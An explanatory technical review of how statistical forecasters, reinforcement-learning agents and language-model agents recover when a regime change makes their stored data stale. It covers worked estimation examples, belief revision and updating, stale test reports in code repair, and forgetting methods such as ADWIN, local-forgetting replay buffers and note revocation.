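# How learning systems recover from a regime change when their stored data is outdated

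## How stored data goes out of date, and why revising from it can repeat the error

Many learning systems keep a *store* of past observations, or of notes made from them, and consult it later. A statistical forecaster refits its model to past measurements. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, keeps training on a *replay buffer* of its earlier actions and their results. An agent built on a large language model writes notes about finished tasks and reads them before the next one.

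When a forecast or plan fails, a learning system normally corrects itself by refitting, reweighting or rereading its stored data and changing its beliefs to match. Each such correction is a *revision*. Revision assumes, usually implicitly, that the process that produced the data is still running. A period in which that process stays the same is a *regime*, and a switch to a different regime is a *regime change*. For example, customers respond to a new tax, a website moves its buttons, or a joint in a robot's arm wears out. Usually nobody tells the system about such changes.

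After a regime change, some stored items are *stale*, meaning that they were true of the earlier regime but are now false or misleading. The system made its original error by relying on these items, and it also relies on them to work out what went wrong. This problem is called concept drift in data mining, non-stationarity in reinforcement learning, and staleness in work on agent memory. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would discard the old data, while others would keep it and either sort it by regime or test it against current conditions before relying on it.

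### An action that stops working

Suppose a system can take either of two actions, A and B, and always picks the one with the higher estimated success rate. A has succeeded in 900 of 1,000 tries, so the system estimates its rate at 90%. Assume B succeeds 60% of the time and the system knows this exactly. Then the regime changes and A's true rate falls to 30%. B now succeeds twice as often as A, so the system should switch at once.

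It takes a long time to do so. If the system estimates A's rate from the whole store, then after n further tries the estimate is, on average,

(900 + 0.3n) / (1,000 + n),

which drops below 0.6 only when n passes 1,000. Until then the system goes on choosing an action that fails seven times in ten. Each of those tries costs 0.3 successes compared with B, so the delay costs about 300 successes in all.

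In general, if an action has N old tries at rate p, its rate changes to q, and a rival action has a rate r between the two, the delay is N(p − r)/(r − q), which grows in proportion to the length of the record. A system with only 100 old tries of A would have switched after 100 new ones, and a system with 10,000 would have needed 10,000.

Using only the most recent part of the store, called a *window*, shortens the delay. If a system uses only its last 100 tries of A, its estimate also starts at 0.9, but each new outcome replaces an old one. The estimate falls by 0.006 per try on average and reaches 0.6 after 50 tries, by which time the system has missed about 15 successes.

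A better method than averaging can still recover slowly if it uses the whole store. Suppose the system compares two hypotheses, that A's rate is 0.9 and that it is 0.3, by their *likelihood*, the probability that each assigns to the full record. Every success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3), and every failure divides them by 7 (0.7 divided by 0.1). On a logarithmic scale, the old record contributes 900 ln 3 − 100 ln 7, about 794, in favour of 0.9. Each new try subtracts 0.7 ln 7 − 0.3 ln 3, about 1.03, on average. The system therefore starts to favour 0.3 after about 770 new tries, compared with 1,000 for averaging.

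The new outcomes, counted on their own from the moment of the change, would bring the odds for 0.3 over 0.9 to 100 to 1 after about five tries. The delay comes from asking which single rate best explains the entire record, when no single rate fits all of it. A system can count from the change only if it knows when the change happened, and whether it can learn this from its own errors is a separate and difficult question.

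### Four mechanisms that keep the error in place

The calculation shows the simplest mechanism, which is that old items outnumber new ones. This affects any method that treats all stored items alike. After 100 tries in the new regime, an agent that samples its training examples at random from the store still gets ten old ones for every new one. The imbalance eventually goes away as long as new data keeps arriving.

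A careful system tests a proposed revision on recorded cases before accepting it, but those cases can come from the same outdated store. Suppose that after those 100 tries somebody proposes the right correction, that A now usually fails. The store now holds 930 successes and 170 failures, so the old prediction ("A will succeed") is right in about 85% of the recorded cases and the correction in about 15%. The correction keeps losing this test until 2,000 new tries have come in, twice as many as the plain average needed to recover. With a larger test sample from the same store, the system would only reject the true belief with greater confidence.

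A system's beliefs also affect which data it collects, because they guide its actions. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of how language-model agents store and recall information, Du (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that an API (an interface through which programs call a service) always returns errors with a certain parameter. The agent never makes that call again, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief. The same thing happens to the system with two actions once it has switched to B. If A's true rate returns to 0.9 the next day, the stored average for A stays just under 0.6, because the system no longer tries A and so gets no new data to update it.

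Retrieval can also bring back outdated notes, because agents often fetch notes by similarity. Software turns each note and query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. Two versions of a fact cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so the search returns both, and their similarity scores don't show which is current. Du describes a personal assistant that sends a card to an old address because its memory doesn't record that the 2024 address replaced the 2022 one. If the two-action system fetched ten equally similar records of A after 100 new tries, about nine of them would come from the old regime.

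*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents whose parameters stay fixed and which adapt only through the history they are given as input. It defines a stored item as valid at a given moment if using it leads to decisions at least as good as ignoring it would, which explains why similarity is the wrong test. The item's value is the expected return with the item in view minus the expected return without it, so a misleading item has a negative value. Age doesn't determine validity under this definition. An old item can be valid because its regime has come back, and a recent one can be invalid because the agent was exploring badly when it made the record. The definition is hard to apply because computing an item's value requires knowing the returns in the present regime, which the agent is still trying to learn.

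### When the agent writes the lesson down

Language-model agents often store conclusions as well as events. In Reflexion, a method Du describes, an agent that fails a task writes a short post-mortem and reads it before the next attempt. This works well on fixed tasks. Du reports that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of small programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without such notes.

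The risk Du sees in it is self-reinforcing error. A written lesson is a *derived belief*, which is computed from stored data and kept separately, usually without the counts and dates that would show how far to trust it. Suppose the system in the example writes "A works reliably" after its first 1,000 tries. That was a fair conclusion at the time, but after the regime change it is stored alongside the individual failures, looks more general and more considered than any of them, and is retrieved every time the system looks up A. It then shapes the next plan, and the system may attribute the failures to bad luck or to its own handling of A.

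Requiring the agent to cite specific episodes for each lesson it writes guards against baseless lessons but does little against staleness, because the agent could support "A works reliably" with 900 real successes from before A changed. Du concedes that the cited evidence may be unrepresentative but still values the citations because a person can audit them. Records of tool use can also go out of date. When an API changes its interface, the recorded ways of calling it stop working, and if the agent does not track versions, a growing share of its records becomes invalid. Du relies on examples rather than measurements, so it remains unclear how often written lessons entrench a false belief in working agents.

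### Revising and updating

Logicians who study belief change met the same difficulty. Their standard rules for changing beliefs are the AGM postulates, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. The guiding idea is to accept the new information and otherwise change as little as possible. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that no single set of such rules can suit every case, and they distinguished two operations. *Revising*, in the logicians' narrow sense, takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, because the earlier beliefs were mistaken or incomplete. *Updating* brings beliefs into line with a world that has changed, as when a company raises an employee's salary and the database has to be changed to match.

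*Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis, 2021) works through their main example. Someone looks into a dim room and sees that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. A robot is then sent in to put the book on the floor if it is on the table, and otherwise to do nothing. What should the person believe afterwards about the magazine?

Two arrangements were possible beforehand:

- the book on the table and the magazine on the floor;
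- the magazine on the table and the book on the floor.

The new fact, that the book is not on the table, is compatible with the old beliefs, so the AGM rules add it to them. This leaves only the arrangement with the magazine on the table, and the person concludes that the magazine is there. But if the book was on the table, the magazine was already on the floor and the robot never touched it. Updating applies the change to each arrangement separately. If the book was on the table, the robot moves it and both items end up on the floor, while nothing changes if the magazine was on the table. The person should conclude that the book is on the floor and that the magazine may be on the table or the floor.

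Let K be the set of worlds that the old beliefs allow and φ the new fact. Revising keeps the most plausible φ-worlds, those where φ is true, according to a single ordering determined by K as a whole. The result is min(φ, ≤K). Updating uses a separate ordering for each world w in K to find the φ-worlds nearest to w, min(φ, ≤w), then takes the union of these sets over all w in K.

The first answer mistakenly combined a statement about the room before the robot's visit (exactly one item is on the table) with a statement about the room afterwards (the book is not on the table). The conclusion can be false of the room at both times. Averaging over the whole store mixes data from two regimes in the same way. After 1,000 new tries, the average gives a success rate of 0.6 for A, which A has not had in either regime.

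Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for updating do not fully prevent this. Aravanis proves that some operators satisfy all of them and still give the same unwanted answers as revising does. To fix this, he proposes adding an axiom of relevance, which requires that changing a possible world to fit the new fact not alter anything in that world unrelated to the fact.

Lang's *Belief Update Revisited* shows that revising can work in a changing world, although papers on belief change often say that one should revise in static worlds and update in changing ones. For revising to work, the language of the beliefs has to stay fixed, a point Lang takes from Friedman and Halpern, and one can keep it fixed by dating every fact. In one of Lang's examples, Alice heads the computer science laboratory and Bob the mathematics laboratory on Monday. On Tuesday one learns that one of them has resigned, and on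 Wednesday that Charles now heads mathematics. With dated facts and the assumption that heads of laboratories tend to stay in post, revising leads to the sensible conclusion that Bob resigned and that Alice was still in charge of her laboratory on Tuesday and is now.

Updating loses the information about Alice because it carries each possible world forward separately and never uses a later observation to rule out an earlier possibility. Lang therefore reads it as a model of one specific case, in which an order to make a statement true is carried out without any report back. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, likewise find that Katsuno and Mendelzon's update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence.

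This matters for learning systems because they seldom initiate the regime change themselves. They must infer it by reasoning backwards from outcomes, which updating in the strict sense does not allow. Dated records make this reasoning possible. The record "A succeeded on try 412" never becomes false, but the undated claim drawn from it, that A succeeds, can go out of date. A system with dated records can consider the hypothesis that A's success rate was 0.9 up to try 1,000 and 0.3 afterwards, and a few new outcomes are enough to make that hypothesis plausible.

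### A stale test report that brought back a bug

Each edit a coding agent makes to a program can make earlier test results out of date. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) measured what happens when a model receives such an outdated result as if it were current.

Gao and colleagues started from 30 small Python repair tasks drawn from HumanEval. For 27 of these, they had both a wrong and a correct version of the program, and they froze both. A model then received one of the frozen programs together with some report about it, and could revise it once or return it unchanged. They used five conditions for the correct version: an up-to-date pass-or-fail result, an up-to-date detailed test report, no report, a neutral text of the same length with no information about the task, and a detailed failure report from the wrong version. They ran every condition five times per task,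 giving 135 revisions per condition, on each of two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. A program counted as correct only if it passed the visible tests and two further sets that the model never saw.

The table shows how many of the 135 correct programs each model broke.

| Report supplied with the correct program | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date pass or fail | 0 | 4 |
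| Up-to-date detailed report | 5 | 4 |
| No report | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| Stale report from the wrong version | 12 | 34 |

The stale report did the most damage in both columns. For the 14B model, it broke 25.2% of correct programs, while the up-to-date report broke 3.0%. That gap of 22.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.9 to 37.0) remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.034). The 12.6-point gap between the stale report and the neutral text does not (p = 0.39). None of the comparisons for the 7B model is significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a stale report is worse than a current one, but only suggestive evidence that it is worse than irrelevant text.

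The neutral text carried no information, yet the 14B model still broke 17 correct programs after reading it. The model changed the code in 77.8% of cases after the neutral text, 81.5% after the stale report and 47.4% after the up-to-date report. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from prompting a model to edit code that was already correct. The content of the stale report would have to account for the rest, since it led to twice as many broken programs as the neutral text with nearly the same amount of editing. The 7B model's five failures under the up-to-date report occurred because the model signaled that it was done and returned no code.

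The clearest case is task 89, a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. The wrong version shifted by 12 and the correct one by 4. Given the correct program and the old failure report, the 7B model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The report's pairs of inputs and expected outputs were accurate, and its only false claim was that it described the current code. The 14B model did not make this mistake, but with the stale report it broke tasks 10 and 46 in all five runs. With the neutral text, it broke task 10 in no runs and task 46 in one. The tasks that fail therefore depend on the model, and each model's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The 14B model's 34 failures came from 12 of the 27 tasks.

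Repeated revision can lower accuracy even when the evidence is up to date. In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues forced the 7B model to revise three times in a row. With up-to-date reports, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision but only 67.3% after the second, although the share that had been correct at some point kept rising. If α is the chance that a revision repairs a wrong program and β the chance that it breaks a correct one, a further revision lowers the expected share of correct programs once that share exceeds α/(α + β). On the 14B model's counts, this threshold is about 0.97 with up-to-date reports (120 repairs, 4 breakages) and 0.875 with neutral text (119 and 17), so a system with worse evidence should stop revising sooner.

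It is uncertain how far this result carries over to the coding agents now in use. Both models are small and date from 2024, the tasks are short public exercises that may have been in the models' training data, and Gao and colleagues say that the result does not establish the same behaviour in large hosted models. They also compared current with outdated test results on 24 real bugs from nine Python projects, but only five of the first 288 runs, with the 14B model, ended in a completed repair that the procedure accepted, which is too few to support a conclusion either way. The experiment also supplied the stale report under a false description, so it does not show what a model would do with an old report that carried its true date. As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose tying each report to the version of the code it describes.

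### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

The drop from 0.9 to 0.3 was abrupt. Shaker and Hüllermeier write in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams* that after an abrupt change, knowledge of the old regime may become completely obsolete, and the learner may have to start from scratch.

Under *gradual* change, old data stays partly relevant for a while. Suppose A's rate falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.3 over 600 tries. B becomes the better choice after 300 tries, though no single outcome is enough to show this. The average over all stored data falls below 0.6 only at try 1,600, so the system switches 1,300 tries late, compared with 1,000 when the change was abrupt.

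A *recurring regime* is an earlier one that returns and makes its stored data valid again. If A goes back to succeeding nine times in ten, the original 1,000 records describe it correctly, and a system that deleted them has to relearn A's success rate. Run and Ding associate abrupt change with quickly suppressing old evidence, gradual drift with smoothing, and recurring regimes with keeping separate long-term records for each regime. These ways of handling memory conflict, and a system generally does not know in advance which pattern it faces.

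Whether old data is still valid also depends on what has changed. Shaker and Hüllermeier use the term *virtual drift* for cases where the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not. For example, a medical model might begin to receive data from older patients, while each symptom still indicates the same conditions as before. The old records are still correct, though the model may need refitting because it now has to be accurate for patients on whom it had little data. A system that treats every shift in its inputs as a regime change would discard good records.

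### Measuring recovery

Average performance is a poor measure of recovery. Over the first 10,000 tries after the change, the whole-store system succeeds 57% of the time and the system with the 100-item window just under 60%, even though the first spends 1,000 tries on the wrong action and the second only 50. In *Memory in Deep Time-Series Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that most evaluations of forecasting models with external memory measure accuracy on the final task, and few measure whether what the memory returned was still valid at the time.

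It is more informative to report the loss just after the change, the time to recover and the final level, each against a baseline. When A fails, the system's success rate drops from 0.9 to 0.3, but half of that drop is unavoidable because the best remaining action succeeds only 60% of the time. The avoidable early loss is therefore 0.3 per try. The system that uses a window and the one that uses the whole store have the same early loss and the same final level of 0.6, so they differ only in how long they take to recover.

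Run and Ding define recovery time as the smallest number of steps k after the change at which performance, averaged over a short stretch starting at k, reaches a chosen fraction of the best policy's performance in the new regime. Performance is averaged because single outcomes are noisy. The choice of fraction matters a lot because a system can reach 80% of the best level quickly but take very long to gain the remaining 20%.

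*Dynamic regret* combines the size of the loss and its duration in one number. It is the total loss compared with a rival that always plays the best action for the current regime:

dynamic regret = Σt (value of the best action at time t − value of the action taken at time t).

Dynamic regret is about 300 successes for the whole-store system and about 15 for the window. The older measure, static regret, compares the system with the best single action over the entire period, so it can be zero even when a system fails to adapt to the change. Over the 1,000 tries before the change and the 1,000 after it, A yields 900 + 300 = 1,200 successes. B also yields 1,200 if its rate was 0.6 throughout. A system that always chose A would therefore have a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 300.

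With real data one usually knows neither when a change occurred nor how well the learner could have done after it. Shaker and Hüllermeier designed their recovery analysis around these two gaps. They take two data sets of the same form, for instance chemical measurements and quality ratings for red wines and for white wines, and shuffle each so that it contains no change of its own. From these they build a third stream that begins as red wine and ends as white. At time t an item comes from the first set with probability

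λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − t₀)/w)),

where t₀ is the midpoint of the change and w its length. A small w gives an abrupt change and a large w a gradual one. They then train the same learner separately on all three streams and plot its performance over time. The two pure streams supply the baseline. In particular, the level that the learner reaches on white wine alone is the most one can expect of it after the change, and a learner that gets back to that level has recovered fully.

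Two numbers summarise the curves. The *duration* is measured from when performance on the mixed stream drops below 95% of the first pure stream's curve to when it recovers to 95% of the second's. This time is divided by the length of the whole stream, so the same delay looks smaller in a longer experiment, and durations are comparable only between streams of equal length. The *maximum performance loss* is the largest relative shortfall against the lower of the two pure curves.

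The protocol contains only one change, and red wine never comes back, so the test cannot show whether a learner set its old data aside or destroyed it. Run and Ding ask that any system said to manage its memory be tested on at least one case in which it should drop its old data and one in which it needs that data again.

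## The case for discarding old data

Data from before a regime change biases whatever a system computes from it, and further training on the same data cannot remove the bias. On this view, a system should delete its old data after a regime change and relearn from new data.

In the earlier example of action A, the store holds 1,000 tries at a success rate of 0.9, followed by 100 at 0.3. The average over the whole store is about 0.85. A model that minimises squared error on the store also ends up at that average, however long it trains, because that figure fits the store best. The estimate has a standard error of only about 0.01, but it is about 0.55 above the current rate. Deleting the first 1,000 tries raises the standard error to about 0.05 but removes the bias. The mean squared error falls by a factor of more than 100, even though the system has deleted ten elevenths of its data.

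In general, when a share s of the store is stale and the true rate has moved from p to q, the average is off by s(p − q). Deleting stale data reduces s at once, whereas new observations reduce it slowly. But deletion improves the estimate only if the rate has changed enough. If A's rate had fallen by less than about 3.5 percentage points, using the whole store would have given a better estimate, because the bias would have added less error than the noise in a sample of 100.

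Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, make a similar argument about neural networks that rehearse stored examples while they learn new ones. Such a network learns in small steps, and the gradient of its error sets the direction of each step. Let g_new be the average gradient on examples from the new regime, g_old the average gradient on examples from the old one, and α the share of stored examples that are up to date. The combined gradient is then

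g_new + α g_new + (1 − α) g_old.

With α = 1, the network moves in the direction that fits the new regime. With α = 0 and old and new gradients of equal length, each step is 45 degrees off that direction if the gradients are at right angles, and the gradients cancel out if they are opposed. Right after the change, g_old is close to zero because the network still fits its old examples. As the network adapts, g_old grows, and if the network cannot fit both regimes, learning stops at a compromise between them, like the 0.85 above. This argument concerns average gradients, so it doesn't cover the extra noise from training on only a few new examples.

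### Fixed windows and discounting

A fixed window deletes the oldest item whenever a new one arrives. A longer window makes the average less noisy but slower to reflect a change. If A's success rate falls from p to q and B's rate is r, the average for A over a window of length w falls below r after about w(p − r)/(p − q) tries, while its standard error shrinks only with the square root of w. With a window of ten, the system would switch to B after about five tries, compared with 50 for a window of 100. But while A still succeeds nine times in ten, about one ten-try stretch in 600 would fall below B's rate of 0.6 by chance. The system would then switch to B and stay there, since it would no longer try A.

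Under gradual change there is a best length. If the rate moves by c per try and single outcomes have variance σ², the average over the window lags by about cw/2 and has variance σ²/w. The mean squared error is lowest at

w = (2σ²/c²)^(1/3).

For the fall from 0.9 to 0.3 over 600 tries, this gives a window of about 78, and for a fall ten times slower, it gives about 363. The designer therefore has to know the speed of the change in advance to choose the window well.

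Exponential discounting keeps every item in the average but multiplies its weight by a factor γ, slightly below 1, each time a new one arrives. The system only has to store a running average m, which it replaces with γm + (1 − γ)x after each outcome x. With γ = 0.99 and a long prior record, the estimate for A crosses 0.6 about 69 tries after the change. For the same noise, a window would have to hold 199 items and would need about 100 tries, so discounting reacts faster to an abrupt change. An item 500 tries old has less than 1% of the weight of the newest.

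This approach has some theoretical support. In the early 1990s Helmbold and Long studied learning when the correct rule changes slightly with every example. They proved that if the change is slow enough, a learner can discard all but a fixed number of recent examples and still keep its error below a chosen level ε. The number it needs is on the order of (d/ε) log(1/ε), where d measures how rich the set of possible rules is. Their guarantee doesn't apply to large, abrupt changes, where shortening the window at the right time helps most.

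### Letting the data set the window

*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) presents FLORA, a learner that discards old data. FLORA receives labelled examples one at a time, keeps a window of recent ones, and describes the current concept with simple rules, such as "small and red". It keeps a rule only while the rule covers at least one example in the window, so when it drops old examples, it also drops the rules that only those examples supported.

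The second version, FLORA2, adjusts the window after each example by looking at its recent accuracy and at its coverage, which is the number of positive examples that its rules explain divided by the number of conditions in those rules. Low coverage means that the rules have become long lists of exceptions. Widmer and Kubat used these settings:

- If coverage is below 1.2, or accuracy is below 70% and falling, FLORA2 suspects a change and drops the oldest 20% of the window.
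- If coverage is above 8 and accuracy above 70%, it drops the two oldest examples, so that the window shrinks by one.
- If coverage is between 4 and 8 and accuracy above 70%, it drops one example, which keeps the window constant.
- Otherwise it drops nothing and lets the window grow.

The first rule shrinks the window quickly. Ten suspicions in a row reduce it from 100 examples to about 14, nine of which arrived after the first suspicion.

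Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA2 on a standard artificial problem in which the target concept changes every 40 examples, from "small and red" to "green or circular" to "medium or large". They measured accuracy on 100 fresh cases after each training example and averaged the results over ten runs. Accuracy dropped sharply at each change and soon approached 100% again. The window usually grew for a short while after a change before it shrank, because FLORA2's recent accuracy falls only after it has made some errors. When the new concept replaced the old one gradually, over 50 to 200 examples, FLORA2 usually regained high accuracy shortly after the transition ended.

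FLORA2's thresholds depend on the task and on the language of the rules, and Widmer and Kubat doubted that anyone could eliminate such settings from the method. It also handles mislabelled examples poorly, because a single counterexample removes a rule from the current hypothesis. A later version, FLORA4, evaluates each rule using a confidence interval around its accuracy instead.

FLORA3, an early system designed to forget, deletes old examples but saves the rules it learned from them, and tries those rules again when it detects a possible change. In a test that cycled through three concepts three times, it recovered faster than FLORA2 in almost all cases when a concept returned. It did worse than FLORA2 when the third concept first appeared, because it sometimes reinstated rules that did not apply.

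Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, replaced the hand-set thresholds with a statistical test. Their method, ADWIN, splits the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point and compares the two averages. If the averages differ by more than chance allows, it drops the older part. For outcomes between 0 and 1, with n₀ items in the older part, n₁ in the newer part and n in all, the permitted difference is

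ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

The user chooses δ, which bounds the probability that ADWIN discards old data from its window at any given step when the average has not changed. Bifet and Gavaldà also bound the probability that it misses a large change. The user does not have to guess how fast the data will change. A second version, ADWIN2, uses less time and memory.

In the example, the averages before and after the change differ by 0.6. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 old tries of A, the permitted difference falls to 0.6 after about 16 new tries, and ADWIN then drops the old record. The length of that record barely affects the delay. ADWIN drops 100 old tries after about 15 new ones and 10,000 after about 19, whereas the plain average needed 100 and 10,000 new tries to recover. If A's rate had fallen by only 0.05, the difference between the averages would on average have stayed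 below the permitted difference however long the system waited. ADWIN would then keep the old data, which would leave a small bias in its estimate.

### Deleting only near the change

All these methods delete by age, so they discard accurate data when only part of the world has changed. If a road closes, a driver needs to forget that the road is open but should remember the rest of the map. In 2020 Van Seijen and colleagues introduced Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), a test of this ability for reinforcement-learning agents. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) used a simplified version that Wan and colleagues published in 2022.

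The agent moves in a space with two end points, T1 and T2. It can enter a zone around T1 but cannot leave it. In the first phase, T1 pays a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2, training starts from anywhere in the space, and the agent learns to head for T1 from most places. In the second phase, the reward at T1 drops to 1 without the agent being told, and all training starts inside the zone around T1. The experimenters then place the agent anywhere in the space and check whether it goes to T2. To pass, it has to replace what it learned about T1, keep what it learned about everywhere else, and combine the two to work out that it should now head for T2, even from places it hasn't recently visited.

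Agents with a learned world model can fail to adapt to a new reward, even though they should be good at it, since they can work out the reward's consequences without experiencing them. Van Seijen and colleagues found that MuZero, a strong game-playing agent of the time, failed a test of this ability. Wan and colleagues found the same for PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that plan or train inside a learned model.

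Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues trace the failure to the ordinary replay buffer, which deletes its oldest transitions first when full. A transition records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. A large buffer keeps many transitions in which the reward at T1 is still 4, so the model overestimates that reward. A small buffer soon discards these outdated transitions, but it also discards everything from outside the zone, and the network forgets what it learned about the rest of the space.

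Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' remedy, the local-forgetting buffer, changes which transition the buffer deletes. When a new transition arrives, the buffer finds all stored transitions that started from a nearby state. If there are already as many as a set limit allows, it deletes the oldest of them and stores the new one. To measure nearness, the researchers first let the agent act at random and train a small network that places two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other, and far apart otherwise. Old transitions from places the agent no longer visits stay in the buffer indefinitely.

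In experiments with ten runs per condition, only the agents with local forgetting adapted and stayed adapted. On a version of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the local buffer held about 30,000 transitions at the end, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million and failed. On a small grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers came close to the best policy for a while, when new rewards outnumbered old ones near T1 and the buffers still held transitions from elsewhere. Performance then declined as those transitions dropped out. In a task where a two-jointed arm reaches for targets, DreamerV2 with a large ordinary buffer estimated the new reward at T1 as about 2.5 instead of 1. With a small buffer, it estimated the reward at T1 correctly but had forgotten the reward at T2.

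Local forgetting assumes that an old transition is suspect if the agent has newer ones from the same place and trustworthy if it does not. That assumption held in the test, but if the reward at T2 had also changed, the buffer would have kept the wrong value because the agent never went there. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only rewards, in tasks that are easy to explore. If actions also start to move the agent differently, the distances between states change and the nearness measure becomes outdated.

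### Deleting by class and refilling

In image classification, deletion can also be limited to particular classes, because the stored examples already have class labels. Ashrafee and colleagues studied networks that learn classes in batches and keep a small buffer of earlier images to avoid forgetting earlier classes. Their method, Adaptive Memory Realignment, tests each class that reappears. A separate pre-trained network measures its uncertainty about the stored images of that class and about the incoming ones. If the two distributions differ by more than a threshold, the method deletes every stored image of that class and replaces them with newly labelled images.

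Waiting for new data to displace old data takes much longer than discarding the old data outright. Many such systems use reservoir sampling, which overwrites stored images at random, regardless of class. Ashrafee and colleagues estimate that when a buffer holds K classes equally, n new images of one class replace only about n/K of that class's old images. In a buffer of 5,000 images split equally among ten classes, 500 new images of one class would replace about 50 of its 500 old ones.

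In their main experiments, Ashrafee and colleagues simulated a regime change by applying a severe permutation to the images of classes the network had already learned. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one such change left an unadapted network with plain replay and a buffer of 5,000 images at 47.6% accuracy. Realignment raised this to 73.9%. Retraining on a full set of newly labelled images raised it to 75.3% but required far more resources. Without adaptation, the change lowered final accuracy by 18.6 points with a buffer of 5,000 and by only 2.0 points with a buffer of 500, though the larger buffer still gave higher accuracy.

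Some of the gain must come from the fresh labels rather than the deletion, because the realigned network also beat the 66.2% that the same method reached when nothing changed. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Realignment can also lower accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a buffer of 500 images holds only two or three per class. One of the five replay methods, tested there with two changes, reached 7.3% accuracy with realignment and 10.7% without it.

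### Revoking an agent's notes

The notes of a language-model agent are separate items of text, so a system can withdraw a single one without retraining anything. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a memory that does this. It files each observation under a key, which says what the observation is about (a user's preferred language, or the tool that works for a type of file), and records the value observed. Two records conflict if they have the same key and different values. Each record carries a count s of later observations that agreed with it and a count f of those that conflicted, and TEPA estimates its validity as

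(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

TEPA revokes a record if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate under the record's key falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. The agent no longer retrieves a revoked record, but the record stays in an archive, where people can inspect it and it can be restored.

The second condition accounts for most revocations of well-established records. A record with 900 confirmations would need more than 2,100 contradictions to meet the first condition, so the lifetime count responds as slowly as the average over a whole store. The recent success rate can fall far enough for the record to be revoked after a handful of failures. But if that rate covers only the last three outcomes, an action that works nine times in ten would fall below the threshold by chance in about 3% of cases, so the rule suits settings where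 a correct record nearly always works.

Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on a simulated stream of 160 tasks, run with 50 random seeds, in which the tool that solves a task changes without notice. During the full-reversal phase, an agent that kept every record active succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, and an agent with no memory succeeded in 30.9%. TEPA succeeded in 95.0%, but in 21.1% when revocation was switched off. Clearing the whole memory after a failure gave 79.6%, so even crude deletion recovered most of the loss. Results were similar when the tasks involved real files and tools.

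The agent did worse with memory than without it because it kept retrieving a record that had once been correct. If the agent sees the outdated record with probability ξ and follows it with probability η, the record causes it to fail in a fraction ξη of tasks. The agent would do better without memory once this fraction exceeds the benefit from records that are still correct. A rule that prefers the newest record also scored 21.0%. The rule stored only successes, and an agent that keeps choosing the old tool has few new successes to store.

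These figures are weak evidence of how a language model would behave, because fixed programs made the decisions in the tool tests and in a further test on changing user preferences. In the preference test, a version of TEPA that tries out records before using them did no better over the whole stream than an agent without memory. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, to answer questions about facts that had been updated. TEPA scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for keeping everything, but so did letting the newest record override older ones. TEPA's score fell to 4.0% when a question required combining several facts, and to zero with very long histories. The method also depends on keys, which are easy to assign to a preference or a tool but hard to assign to a general lesson such as "A works reliably".

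### Forgetting replay when a robot's dynamics change

Wear in a robot's joints or a change in its load can affect every transition in its replay buffer at once, so local deletion helps little. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) tested wholesale forgetting in this situation with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a compact world model and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. The agent's task was to make a simulated two-legged figure walk.

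Yang trained one agent for 150,000 frames, until it had settled, and saved it together with its buffer of about 150,000 transitions. From this checkpoint Yang started three versions, which ran for another 130,000 frames. With 90,000 frames to go, the simulator either doubled gravity, which stands in for a heavier load, or halved the force of the motors, which stands in for wear. The three versions responded differently:

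- Passive retraining carried on as before with the full buffer.
- The second version replaced the part of the world model that predicts what happens next with an untrained one, and kept the policy and the encoder, the part that turns observations into the model's internal representation.
- Forgetting kept all the networks and capped the buffer at the 10,000 most recent transitions. As the buffer deletes its oldest items first, the old regime was gone after about 10,000 frames.

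The reasoning behind the third response is that heavier gravity changes how the body moves but not how sensor readings correspond to its posture. The encoder should therefore still be valid, and only the predictions need refitting. The table gives the average return per episode over three seeds. Before the change, this average was about 900.

| Change | Frames since the change | Passive retraining | Fresh dynamics model | Forgetting |
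|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| | Whole period | 260 | 351 | 414 |
| Motor force halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
| | Whole period | 173 | 354 | 404 |

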